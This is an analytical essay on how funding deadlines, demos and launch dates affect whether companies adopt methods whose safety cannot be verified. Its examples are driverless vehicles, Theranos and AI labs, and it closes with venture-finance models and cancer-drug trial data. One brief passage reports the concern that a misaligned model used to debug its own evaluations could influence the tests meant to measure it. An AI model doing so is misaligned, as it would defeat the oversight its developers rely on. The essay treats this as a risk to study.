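# How funding deadlines, demos and launch dates affect the choice of methods that cannot be verified

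## The claim, its terms and its four premises

Companies that build driverless vehicles, medical devices and AI models work towards dates such as when their cash runs out, when an investor or chief executive comes to look, and when a customer expects the product. In early 2018 Uber's self-driving unit was preparing a ride for the company's new chief executive, which its leaders hoped to give around April, Business Insider reported later that year. Theranos, a blood-testing company, told a pharmacy chain that its analyser would be ready for use in shops by the fourth quarter of 2010, according to a regulator's complaint described by the Los Angeles Times (2018). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, citing the Financial Times, reported that testers had days to examine OpenAI's model o3 in 2025, whereas GPT-4 was tested for six months.

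One claim is that deadlines change which method a team chooses, because engineers who are short of time settle for methods whose safety nobody can check before the decision is due. A more modest claim is that deadlines make teams test less. The two are easy to confuse because both end with a product in use and too little evidence behind it. But evidence of hurried testing does not by itself show that a team chose a different method, and the two problems have different remedies.

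### The terms

A young technology company usually spends more than it earns. The staff glossary of the SEC (2024), the US securities regulator, defines burn rate as the rate at which a company spends its cash, often stated per month. Orrick's *Runway*, a law firm's glossary entry, defines runway as the time a private company has before it can no longer pay its expenses. A company with $12 million in the bank that burns $1 million a month has a runway of twelve months. Its engineers have less time, because the company must raise new money before its cash runs out. If that takes four months, they have eight months to produce something worth showing.

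In a funding round, investors typically pay in a sum and receive shares, or a right to shares later. The seed round usually comes first, with money often coming from friends and family, wealthy individuals or early-stage funds. Lettered rounds follow, and each letter roughly marks a stage the company should have reached. According to the SEC glossary, Series A often supports a company with a first set of customers and a proof of concept, Series B one that is scaling up production, and Series C one that is preparing to sell shares to the public. Staged funding means paying in rounds and deciding each one on what the company can show at the time. Before paying, investors carry out due diligence, which the same glossary describes as a review of legal and financial disclosures, with requests for information and meetings with management. Investors can also ask for a technical test of the product,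 but nothing in that description requires one.

A demo is a short showing of a system to people who decide on money or approval, such as investors, a customer, an official or, as at Uber, the company's own chief executive. A launch date is a public or contractual date by which a product must be in use. A team can face both at once. Besides the executive's ride, Uber had planned to open a self-driving service in Arizona by December 2018, Fortune (2018) reported. After a launch, the system has to work for strangers every day, rather than once in front of a few people as in a demo.

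Verification means gathering evidence, before a method is used, that puts an upper limit on how often it fails in ways that matter. Learning from accidents among customers doesn't count, because that evidence comes after use. A general impression that the system works doesn't count either, because it puts no limit on the failure rate. Failures that matter include missing a pedestrian but not a jerky stop.

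A method is unverifiable by the date if the team cannot gather that evidence before the decision with the resources it has. The same method may become verifiable with another year or ten times the testers. Other methods may be impossible for anyone to verify at any date with present knowledge. The two situations look much alike to people inside a company a month before launch.

### The four premises

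Taken apart, the claim is a short argument:

1. Funders, executives and regulators decide on money and approval at particular dates.
2. They decide largely on performance they can see.
3. Verification takes time and has little to show at the date.
4. Teams therefore choose methods that perform by the date, even when nobody can verify them.

Investors have a good economic reason to set dates for decisions. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014), in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, give the example of a project that costs $110 and has a 1 percent chance of being worth $10,000, and is otherwise worth nothing. Its expected payoff is $100, which is $10 less than its cost, so no investor should fund it outright. Now suppose a preliminary experiment has a 10 percent chance of success, and that after a success the project has a 10 percent chance of working. The project would then be worth $1,000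 less $110, or $890, so an investor who can stop after a failed experiment should be willing to pay up to $89 for the experiment. Funding in stages can therefore make a losing investment worthwhile, and it also creates a point at which someone looks at a result and decides whether the company continues.

Kaplan and Strömberg's *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World* (2003) covers 213 investments in 119 companies by 14 venture capital partnerships, and about 73 percent of the financings carried some explicit contingency. Even when a contingency names no date, the point at which the company runs out of cash can act as a deadline, because a company that has not met its milestone by then may not get another chance.

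The case for the second premise, that visible performance determines the decision, is more mixed. Kerr and colleagues point out that a few investors often decide whether a company continues well before it competes for customers or brings in more cash than it spends, so they can't yet judge it by its results in the market. Early judgement is also poor. At one successful venture capital firm, the correlation between the scores partners gave a company at the first investment and the eventual return was 0.1. This shows how little investors can foresee, but not what they looked at, and investors who know that first impressions are unreliable might ask for harder evidence. Regulators often do. When the person deciding insists on evidence of safety, developers need that evidence by the deadline, which may push them towards methods that can be verified.

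Verification is slow for rare failures because a team must observe a large amount of use before it can rule them out. Advanced AI is also difficult to verify because, as Cotra writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control, and it is hard to bound the risk with confidence even over a period of months. Testing has also tended to happen late. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outside evaluators until recently often worked on the final version of a model shortly before its public release. A test at that stage can delay the product, but it comes too late to influence the developer's choice of training methods, which is the subject of the fourth premise.

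The fourth premise does not follow from the other three, despite the "therefore". It also requires that the team have two methods to choose from, and that the one that performs sooner be harder to verify. Suppose a team has T months. Method A will look passable at T, and gathering the evidence for it takes a months. Method B will look impressive at T, and its evidence takes b months, with b greater than T. A funder who sees only performance prefers B. A funder who also values evidence may prefer A, but only if a is no greater than T. If both methods take longer than T to verify, the team will have a demo and incomplete evidence whichever it picks, and even a conscientious funder will prefer B unless they give credit for partial evidence. So a deadline puts the unverifiable method at a disadvantage only in fields where a verifiable rival could be ready in time.

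### Test cutting, concealment and method substitution

Accounts of rushed projects tend not to distinguish between several reactions to a deadline. One is test cutting, which means keeping the method but shortening or narrowing the checks on it. For OpenAI's release of GPT-4o in May 2024, for example, testers compressed the safety evaluations into a single week, according to a Washington Post report that the Sun Journal carried. The employees in that report complained about the testing, but did not allege that OpenAI had built the model differently to meet the date.

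Concealment changes what outsiders learn. Theranos's technology was not ready when it was due in its first drugstores in September 2013, and executives allegedly had engineers adapt commercially available machines without telling the company's partners, the Press Herald reported from the SEC's complaint. A modified analyser is a new method that needs its own checks, but the SEC charged the company and its executives with misleading investors about what the proprietary analyser could do.

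Method substitution means replacing a method with one that performs well sooner but is harder to verify. For example, a driverless-car team might have separate programs for detecting objects, predicting their movement and planning a path. Engineers can test each program alone, but the car drives badly and the demo is in six months. The team switches to end-to-end learning, which trains one neural network to go from sensor input to action, with no steps between that can be checked separately. The car soon drives smoothly. The team may test it for as many hours as before, or more, and still know less about when it will fail.

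The strong form of the claim covers only method substitution. The distinction matters in practice because a team that cut its tests can run them with another month, and disclosure ends concealment. A team that has substituted its method gains much less from the extra month, because going back means throwing away the work that made the demo possible and whatever it has since built on the new method.

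Teams can also respond honestly to a deadline by missing it or shipping less. According to a member of OpenAI's preparedness team, the company had agreed that if the evaluations of GPT-4o turned up anything alarming, it would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. Cases like this rarely become scandals, so a collection of notorious failures will overstate how often deadlines cause harm.

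### What would support the fourth premise

Good evidence would have three parts: a record of the choice from the time it was made, a rejected alternative that the team could have verified more easily, and the date as a stated reason for rejecting it. If there was no alternative, the team did not substitute one method for another. If the date is not among the stated reasons, we know only that the choice came before a deadline, which is true of nearly every choice in a company that depends on successive funding rounds.

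The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic published with the model in February 2026, comes fairly close to documenting such a choice. Anthropic wrote that it had used the model extensively to debug the infrastructure for the model's own evaluations, analyse results and fix problems "under time pressure". It recognised the danger that a misaligned model, one pursuing goals its developers did not intend, could influence the tests meant to measure it. The card records the choice and the shortage of time, but only implies the alternative, presumably people doing more of that work themselves. The substitution also concerns the testing tools, not the way Anthropic trained the model. Anthropic did not think the risk significant in this case, but it warned that under compressed timelines teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand", which is almost word for word the fourth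 premise, stated as a forecast.

The evidence from Uber is weaker on the decisive point because accounts of the motive conflict. Matousek and Bort, citing employees and documents, report in *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term* that emergency braking was turned off partly to impress the chief executive. In an email quoted by Business Insider, the engineers themselves gave safety as the reason.

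Testimony about pace is easier to find. David Robinson oversaw safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's frontier-model launches. After resigning, he wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thinks necessary (quoted in The Express Tribune, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Even if Robinson's remark is accurate, it is evidence only of pressure, and we can't tell from it whether a team tested too little or chose a different method.

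The three-part standard is demanding, perhaps too demanding. Engineers seldom write down that they picked a technique because of a demo, so the lack of such a record is only weak evidence against the premise. Comparisons could show whether teams with short runways adopt hard-to-verify methods more often than similar teams with long ones, or whether teams switch to them more often in the months before a funding round. Either pattern would suggest that dates matter, but wouldn't show what any one team turned down.

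### Rival explanations

Engineers may have adopted the new method simply because it was better. In that case, they would have adopted it without a deadline, and teams with years of funding left should be adopting it too. A method can perform better and still be harder to verify, and a team may knowingly accept that trade-off for reasons unrelated to the deadline.

Competitors may have caused the rush. The sources in The Decoder's account say that OpenAI wanted faster releases to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI, and Uber's employees also described pressure to catch up. The effects of competition and deadlines are hard to separate because rivals often determine the date. When they do, competition affects engineers through the deadline, and a company that delays its launch alone may only fall behind. Competition can also affect a team that has no deadline but wants to be ahead.

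The team may instead have been overconfident. The OpenAI employees who disliked the compressed GPT-4o evaluations nonetheless expected the model to pass. People who are sure of a result will skimp on checking it even when they have time. A delay helps show which explanation is right, because a team that was short of time will use the extra weeks to test, while an overconfident one will probably add features.

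Uber's employees also gave explanations that had little to do with the ride. One engineer blamed poor communication, saying teams didn't know when another team had disabled a feature. Several sources pointed to bonuses for reaching milestones quickly, though Uber said only a few people had received them. Such a bonus is close to a funding deadline, except that the money goes to the employee instead of the company.

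Selection by investors could produce the same result without any team changing its mind. Venture capitalists favour fields where early experiments are cheap and large returns come quickly. Kerr and colleagues describe how venture capitalists invested heavily in biofuels and solar technology for a brief period, then largely stopped funding new renewable energy producers, which have to prove themselves at large scale. If funders treat methods within a field the same way, the companies that survive will be those whose methods looked good early. Nobody would find a change of method in the surviving companies' records, because the teams that chose the slower, checkable method would have run out of money.

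## What can be verified before a deadline

A few weeks of tests are enough to show that some failures are rare, but a small company would need decades to show this for others, such as fatal crashes.

### Why the evidence is missing

A product can reach its launch date without evidence of safety because nobody ran the tests, the tests take longer than the team has, or nobody knows which tests would show whether the product is safe.

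An air bag whose maker has skipped the usual tests is unverified, but engineers can still test it in a laboratory before the car goes on sale, for example by measuring how fast it inflates at different temperatures. The death rate of a new fleet of driverless trucks is usually unverifiable by the launch date. Engineers know how to measure it, by driving the trucks and counting deaths, but a small fleet can't cover enough miles in time.

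Nobody knows how to verify that a large neural network will recognise every pedestrian it meets. According to the US National Academies report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a mathematical proof is out of reach because it would need a precise statement of what the network should do, and it is unclear how anyone would specify that an image contains a car. Engineers can prove narrower properties, such as that the network's answer stays the same when the pixels change by less than a set amount, but the methods for doing so don't scale to large networks.

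More money or a later launch can make slow tests possible, and a budget cut or an earlier launch can rule them out. When nobody knows how to verify a method, a larger budget only buys more tests that don't answer the question. Precise proofs about neural networks, for instance, work by repeatedly splitting a problem into smaller cases, and the National Academies note that the computation required grows exponentially with the depth of the splitting. If each level doubles the work, ten times the computing power gets a team only about three levels deeper. At the end of 2024, when the committee's survey of the field ends, researchers were still comparing the leading methods on collections of small images, at a scale orders of magnitude below that of the vision models then in use. Funding more research could change this, but a team can't know whether a discovery will come before its deadline.

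Whether a method can be verified also depends on the claim made about it. The makers of a driving network may not yet have measured how often it misses pedestrians in daylight. They may not have driven enough miles by the launch to put an upper limit on its death rate, and they may have no way of knowing how it will respond to objects unlike any in its training data. Engineers can add a detector for unfamiliar objects and test it on objects they held back from training. But the test is valid only if the held-back objects resemble the ones the car will meet later, and the committee found that nobody can check this before deployment.

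### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of trials and the trials are independent. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen no failures can rule out, at the conventional 95 percent confidence level, any p that would make this chance less than 5 percent. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

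After 300 trials without a failure, a tester can be 95 percent confident that the system fails less than once in a hundred. A bound of one in a million takes 3 million such trials. Testing is therefore much more manageable when the failures that matter are common. A single clinical trial can measure how often an autonomous diagnostic misses a disease, for example, because every patient who has the disease is a test case. The National Academies give an error rate of one in a billion as a common baseline for safety-critical systems, while the best image classifier they cite is wrong 3 percent of the time. Demonstrating the baseline rate would take 3 billion trials without a failure.

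The rule also holds only if the trials resemble real use and the system stays the same throughout. Both conditions are hard for a young company to meet, because it tends to test where testing is convenient and keeps changing its software.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013, motor vehicle crashes killed 1.09 Americans per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 percent confidence that a driverless fleet's death rate was no higher, its operator would have to drive it about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars running day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

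Even that figure is a minimum. A fleet as safe as human drivers would average three deaths in 275 million miles and have only a 5 percent chance of none. A fleet with a tenth of the human death rate would still fail the test about one time in four. Kalra and Paddock therefore also asked how many miles an operator would need to estimate a failure rate to within 20 percent, and how many to detect that a fleet is 20 percent better than human drivers. The table gives their answers for deaths, injuries and crashes at 95 percent confidence. The last row also allows a 20 percent chance of missing a real improvement.

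| What the operator wants to show | Deaths (human rate 1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures in testing | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| Rate known to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
| Rate 20 percent lower than the human one | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

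A start-up can drive far fewer miles. If it has 20 trucks, each driving 500 miles a day, and funding for 18 months, the trucks will cover about 5.5 million miles. If nobody dies, the upper bound on the death rate is 3 divided by 5.5 million, or about 55 deaths per 100 million miles. That is 50 times the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. The national rate changes from year to year, but even at 1.2 the multiple would be about 45.

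Investors can learn very little about a fleet's death rate from such a record. A fleet ten times as deadly as human drivers would have a better than even chance of getting through the 18 months without killing anyone. A company that had seen no deaths by the time its funding ran out therefore couldn't tell whether its fleet was that dangerous or safer than human drivers.

The company would need about 1,000 trucks to reach 275 million miles in the same 18 months. With 20 trucks, it would need 75 years. Few start-ups could afford 1,000 trucks, and the test would also put other people on the road at risk. If the trucks were ten times as deadly as human drivers, about 30 people would die during the test. Safety drivers would lower that number, but the test would then measure the combined safety of the truck and its driver.

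### Testing the parts and testing the whole

Engineers can sometimes reduce the number of tests they need by testing a system in pieces. Suppose a truck hits a pedestrian only if its cameras and its radar both miss the person. Engineers test each on 30,000 encounters and see no misses, so the rule of three puts each miss rate below about one in 10,000. If the cameras and the radar fail independently, the chance that both miss the same person is then below roughly one in 100 million. Testing the whole truck to that standard would take 300 million encounters. But the smaller number of tests is enough only if the failures are independent, and heavy rain might well make both sensors fail at once.

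Engineers can test a hand-engineered driving system in parts before they test the assembled vehicle. In the typical design that the National Academies describe, eight vision components handle different sensors and detection tasks. Other modules combine their outputs and locate the vehicle on a map, planners choose a path, and a controller carries it out. Safety engineers set a tolerable level of risk for the whole vehicle and, according to the National Academies, often try to divide it among the parts. They can then test each part against its own requirements.

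End-to-end learning removes most of the places where engineers could set such requirements. They can't require a component to detect pedestrians at 60 metres if no component has that job. They can only specify what the whole vehicle should do, so they have to test it by counting miles again.

Engineers also find it harder to trace the causes of failures in a network without intermediate outputs. According to the National Academies, after an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, investigators found that its perception system had switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, which delayed the braking. Engineers who know that can work on the classifier and test it again. A network without intermediate outputs may have no classification to inspect, so engineers usually retrain it on more examples. Retraining can also change how the network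 behaves in other situations, in which case the earlier tests no longer fully apply.

In practice the two designs overlap. The vision components in a "hand-engineered" car are neural networks, specified by training examples instead of a written document. Engineers can test them separately but can't prove much about them. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes a hybrid of modular services and end-to-end learning that engineers could still interpret and debug. According to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, developers can also add mechanisms that monitor or constrain the learned planner on the road without abandoning end-to-end learning. The survey also finds that the public evidence for the safety of these systems is still mostly benchmark scores, and that formal verification is much less developed. A team that switches to end-to-end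 learning, as Tesla did, gives up some checks, and how many depends on what it builds around the network.

Teams have a serious reason to accept that loss, because rule-based systems adapt poorly to situations their designers did not foresee, and systems that learn from data adapt better. A programmer who never thought of a mattress on the motorway will not have written a rule for it, but a network trained on millions of miles of driving may have learned to steer around many kinds of debris. The National Academies name this flexibility, in places full of unfamiliar obstacles and vehicles, as one of the main reasons for using machine learning in safety-critical systems.

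The evidence on how well end-to-end learning handles rare situations is mixed, however. In one competition, drones trained by trial and error beat the Swiss drone-racing champion by half a second, but human champions easily beat the drones after a small change to the track. Training usually minimises the average error, so it tends to give up accuracy in rare cases to gain it in common ones. *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) quotes Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist on the committee, as saying that such systems "tend to fail when they encounter novelty". A network will probably do better than hand-written rules in unusual situations that resemble something in its training data, but there is much less reason to expect this in situations that don't. Both kinds are rare, so the team will have few test results for either by the deadline. Better handling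 of rare situations is the benefit that best justifies end-to-end learning, but this lack of results makes it one of the hardest to demonstrate.

### Evidence that comes sooner

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't establish safety, and that developers should supplement it with methods such as simulation and pilot studies. These methods save time by assuming things that developers would otherwise have to demonstrate on the road.

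Counting minor events is the simplest of these methods. The start-up's 20 trucks would cover 1.6 million miles in a little over five months and 3.9 million in thirteen. With a perfect record, the first distance is enough to show that they match the human rate for reported crashes, and the second is enough for injuries. A perfect record is hard to achieve, since human drivers would have about ten reported crashes in 5.5 million miles. But if the fleet is much safer than human drivers, the start-up will be able to show this fairly soon, because a large difference takes fewer miles to detect than a small one.

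Anyone who uses minor crashes to draw conclusions about deaths has to assume that the two are related for machines as they are for people. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in several US cities, publishes data that can be used to test this assumption. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, they had 82 percent fewer crashes that injured someone and 95 percent fewer that caused serious injury or death. The figures imply about 180 injury crashes, including about three serious ones. If the same share of injury crashes had been serious as for human drivers, there would have been about ten serious crashes.

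In this case the usual ratio would have made the cars look more dangerous than they were. Another system could have few minor crashes but one rare, lethal fault, and a count of minor crashes would make it look safe. Self-driving cars also have a different mix of crashes from human drivers. Waymo's cars had 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48 percent fewer rear-end injury crashes.

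Simulation can provide evidence about fatal crashes without anyone dying. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with their software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the driver who had to respond. These results depend on simulated sensors and road users behaving like real ones. Software might also cause kinds of fatal crashes that no human driver would, and records of human crashes won't include those.

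The National Academies recommend a broader version, in which engineers list the situations a vehicle will face and require a certain accuracy in each. A dangerous but uncommon turn across a pedestrian crossing then gets its own tests, so good results on empty roads can't offset bad ones there. The method depends on a complete list, which is harder to write for a car than for a warehouse robot with predictable surroundings.

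Companies can also launch in stages, starting with a few vehicles on a few streets and expanding as the record grows. Evidence from one stage counts as verification for the next because the company gathers it before expanding. That evidence doesn't exist when the first stage begins, so someone has to decide on weaker evidence that the risk to people on those streets is acceptable. The company must also assume that the next stage will be like the last. Waymo's published comparison covers surface streets in cities without appreciable snow, so it is poor evidence about motorways or snowy winters.

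Waymo's total is now almost exactly the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, yet the company says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. It also pools the crashes from all its software releases, because dividing them would weaken the statistics. The data are therefore strong evidence that the service as a whole has been much safer than human driving in those cities, but weaker evidence about the safety of the next release, since an update could introduce a new fault.

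### How a safety case works

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It begins with a broad claim, such as that a truck is acceptably safe on a particular motorway in dry weather. The team divides this into smaller claims: that the truck detects people in the road, detects changes in the weather, and stops safely if a sensor fails. For each claim, the team supplies evidence and explains why it is good enough. UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products, requires this chain of reasoning for every safety claim.

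The format lets a team use different kinds of evidence where each works best. According to *IDDMBSE* (2026), which describes an engineering framework for autonomous systems, mathematical models soon stop matching the details of the real system, tests can't guarantee that there are no faults, and monitoring during use can't shape the design. The truck's makers might prove that the emergency-stop logic always responds to a stop command, test how the truck handles pedestrians in simulation and ordinary driving on the road, and add a monitor that makes the truck pull over in fog. Each kind of evidence covers a gap in the others, and the company may be able to collect all of them within 18 months.

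However, no formula combines these items into a failure rate. The argument depends on the smaller claims together covering every serious hazard, and the people who write the claims usually want to launch. A good safety case therefore also lists defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), from the University of Warwick, traces claims, evidence and possible defeaters for a vehicle that uses end-to-end learning. At the top level, it divides the safety case by stage of development (setting requirements, checking the system and following it after deployment) rather than by vehicle part. This makes a safety case possible for a system with few separable parts. But evidence that a team worked carefully is only indirect evidence of how the network will behave on the road.

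Showing that a modular vehicle is safe can also be difficult. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* expects current methods of arguing for safety part by part to reach their limits in fully autonomous vehicles, because they don't handle circular reasoning well. The reasoning would be circular if, say, the safety case for the planner relied on the detector rarely missing anyone, while the safety case for the detector relied on the planner always slowing down in poor visibility.

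A safety case also goes out of date when the software changes, and *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) notes significant practical challenges in maintaining one over a system's lifetime. The paper presents a tool that rewrites the relevant part of the argument whenever a specification or verification result changes. This reduces paperwork, but somebody still has to check the new version of the system, which takes most of the time when the evidence is miles driven on the road.

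A team that is short of time can fill gaps in a safety case with its own judgement. A critical reader can see where it has done so, which is an advantage over an ordinary test report and matters most when the safety case is a condition of launch. Waymo uses its safety case and related procedures to decide whether a release is safe enough before it goes out, then uses crash data to check whether those procedures work. After 271 million miles, it has good grounds for trusting them. A company preparing its first launch can write a safety case in the same form, but it has no record of its own to check its judgement against.

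## Runway and staged funding

After 18 months, the start-up with 20 trucks would return to its investors having driven 5.5 million miles but knowing almost nothing about how often its trucks kill people. How its engineers spend those months depends partly on what the investors reward at that meeting.

### Why investors pay in rounds

*Team Production in Venture Capital Investing* describes staged financing as investing only enough for the entrepreneur to reach the next milestone. A short runway is therefore partly deliberate, because it preserves investors' option to stop. That option made the $110 project in Kerr and colleagues' example worth trying.

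Investors check on companies more often when the companies are harder to judge. *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital* (Gompers, 1995) studied a random sample of 794 venture-backed companies and found that investors monitored them more frequently in industries that had fewer tangible assets and spent more on research. If a haulage firm fails, its investors can sell the trucks, but a half-trained driving network is worth little to anyone else. Companies whose methods are hard to judge may therefore face more funding decisions than companies with simpler products.

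When investors decide whether to pay the next instalment, the founder has more at stake than they do. If they wrongly continue, they lose that instalment, but if they stop, the founder usually loses the company, and test results that arrive a month later can't bring it back. Founders therefore have a strong reason to produce a good signal by the decision date, whether or not the project is good.

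### What founders do before the next round

Cornelli and Yosha (2003), in *Stage Financing and the Role of Convertible Securities*, modelled what they call window dressing. When an investor can abandon a project, the entrepreneur has an incentive to make its short-term performance look better than it is, so that the investor is less likely to stop. For example, a truck company might rehearse its software on the one route that investors will see. In their model, the right kind of convertible security, which the investor can exchange for shares, removes this incentive.

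Laux (2026), in *Financing Constraints, Performance Manipulation, and Founder Replacement*, finds that the problem is worst for founders who need the most outside money. In this model, a good project always produces a good signal, and a bad one does so with a probability m that depends on how much the founder manipulates. The founder chooses

m = (1 − a)(B − Y)/k,

where a is the chance that the project is good, B is what the founder personally gains from continuing, Y is what the founder receives if investors stop, and k measures how costly it is to manipulate the signal. A founder who would receive as much from stopping as from continuing has no reason to manipulate. But a company that needs a lot of outside money can't promise its founder a large payment for stopping and still offer investors an adequate return.

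Laux's numerical example is about investors who may replace a founder, but the incentive is the same. A founder who needs to raise 4.32 units of money or less doesn't manipulate. Laux's formulas imply that a weak founder would get a good signal about 8 percent of the time when raising 4.60, about 15 percent at 4.78, and about 37 percent at 5.01, the most that investors would put up. Laux also expects more manipulation in artificial intelligence and biotechnology, because outsiders find it hard to evaluate the measures of progress there. Researchers could test this, for example by checking whether early results predict later ones less well in those fields.

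Yung (2018) finds in another model that paying in rounds can lead to more or less manipulation than paying everything at once. A founder who has to raise the entire sum in one meeting also has a lot at stake in that meeting. In Yung's model, what founders do in early rounds also affects how much they manipulate later.

Window dressing leaves the project unchanged, so it can explain a flattering demo but not a change of method. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied how people divide their effort, which is closer to the decisions engineers make. In their model, when an employer rewards a worker for a task it can measure, the worker takes time away from tasks it can't measure. Their main example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

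Holmstrom and Milgrom also discuss home remodelling contracts, which seldom reward the builder for finishing on time, although delays are common and can be very disruptive. Clauses that do so are common in commercial construction. Their explanation is that commercial buildings are more standardised, so the buyer can specify and monitor their quality. A homeowner can't easily measure care or attention to detail, and a bonus for speed would lead the builder to spend less time on both. If the job is worthless without that care, the best contract in their model pays a fixed sum with no bonus. They acknowledge another plausible reason: homeowners often change the design partway through.

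A funding round works like a very large bonus for whatever investors can see. An hour an engineer spends on the demo may improve the chance of getting the money, while an hour spent looking for rare failures probably won't, so testing is likely to be cut. Investors can't simply adopt the homeowner's solution of paying regardless of results, because they would give up the option to stop funding. They could learn to measure the safety work, as the commercial buyer did, but this is difficult for rare failures.

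Even if investors understand all this and discount what they see, the incentive may remain. In the model in Stein's *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (1989), managers of publicly traded companies give up good investments to raise current earnings. They keep doing this even though investors expect it, allow for it and are not fooled.

Suppose every team can add 10 points to its demo score by spending two months polishing the demo instead of working on reliability. Investors know this and subtract 10 points from every score. A team whose true score is 60 shows 70 if it polishes, and investors read that as 60. If it doesn't polish, it shows 60 and investors read that as 50. Each team is better off polishing, although all of them would gain if they could agree not to.

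The managers in Stein's model do real damage to the company, unlike founders who only make a signal look better. If the investment they give up is a method that engineers could have verified, this is method substitution. But Stein wrote about earnings and the stock market, and applying the model to a start-up's choice of technique assumes that the checkable method costs more now and brings its benefits later.

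### A choice between two methods

An example with invented numbers shows when runway would change that choice. A team can use method A, which engineers can check, or method B, which is opaque but performs well early. The founders receive 100 if the company wins its next round and launches without a serious failure, and nothing otherwise. A serious failure costs people outside the company 1,000.

With 12 months of cash, A has a 30 percent chance of winning funding and a 1 percent chance of serious failure after launch. For B, the figures are 70 percent and 10 percent. The founders expect 0.30 × 0.99 × 100 = 29.7 from A and 0.70 × 0.90 × 100 = 63 from B, so they choose B. Outsiders' expected losses are 3 under A and 70 under B. With these losses subtracted, A is worth 26.7 and B is worth minus 7, so the founders' choice is worse than having no company.

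If the company has 24 months and the chances of funding rise to 80 percent for A and 85 percent for B, the founders expect 79.2 from A and 76.5 from B, so they choose A.

| Cash and method | Chance of funding | Chance of serious failure after launch | Founders expect | Outsiders expect to lose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months, A | 30% | 1% | 29.7 | 3 | 26.7 |
| 12 months, B | 70% | 10% | 63 | 70 | −7 |
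| 24 months, A | 80% | 1% | 79.2 | 8 | 71.2 |
| 24 months, B | 85% | 10% | 76.5 | 85 | −8.5 |

The founders prefer A when its chance of funding is more than about 91 percent of B's. A's chance is 43 percent of B's with 12 months of cash and 94 percent with 24 months, so the longer runway narrowly switches their choice from B to A. If A's chance of funding after 24 months were 77 percent instead of 80, they would still choose B.

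The conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that an extra year helps A far more than B. This is plausible if the team uses the year to gather evidence and investors credit the team for it. If investors look only at the demo, and B still gives the better one, a longer runway doesn't change the choice of method.

The example also assumes that founders lose everything in a serious failure. If they can sell their shares before the failure, A is worth 80 to them and B is worth 85, so they choose B even with 24 months.

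The choice also depends on what the founders believe about B. In the 24-month case, they prefer A only if they think B's chance of serious failure is above roughly 7 percent. But B is opaque, so they have little evidence about that chance, and an optimistic founder who guesses 5 percent will choose B. A team that can use the extra year to bring the true figure down to 5 percent will also choose B, though its choice is less harmful.

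The outsiders' loss of 1,000 doesn't influence the founders because they don't pay it. If they had to pay about half, they would choose A even with 12 months of cash. A start-up that is nearly out of money usually couldn't pay damages that large.

With the same numbers, selection by investors could strongly favour opaque methods even if no founder changed course. If 100 companies committed to A and 100 to B all had 12 months of cash, about 30 of the first group and 70 of the second would be left after the next round.

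### Young drug companies and their only product

Drug trials provide some evidence on whether a shortage of cash leads companies to make worse decisions. Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, followed 235 cancer drug candidates that entered human trials between 1990 and 2002, all sponsored by publicly traded companies. Phase I trials are small and mainly test safety, Phase II trials also test whether the drug works, and Phase III trials may involve thousands of patients. After Phases I and II, the company has to decide whether to pay for the next, more expensive phase.

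The study compared mature companies with young ones, defined as those with annual revenues of $30 million or less. Young companies moved 61 percent of their candidates from Phase I to Phase II within two years, compared with 45 percent at mature companies. In the Phase II trials that followed, tumours shrank on average in about 6 percent of the young companies' patients and 12 percent of the mature companies'. Of the 59 candidates that young companies had advanced, 51 failed to reach Phase III within the next three years.

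Guedj and Scharfstein divided the young companies at $30 million in cash and found that those with less cash advanced fewer weak candidates. This is the opposite of what we would expect if a short runway were the cause.

| Sponsor | Candidates in Phase I | Entered Phase II within two years | Of those, entered Phase III within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mature companies | 139 | 63 (45%) | 22 (35%) |
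| Young companies with less cash | 55 | 28 (51%) | 7 (25%) |
| Young companies with more cash | 41 | 31 (76%) | 1 (3%) |

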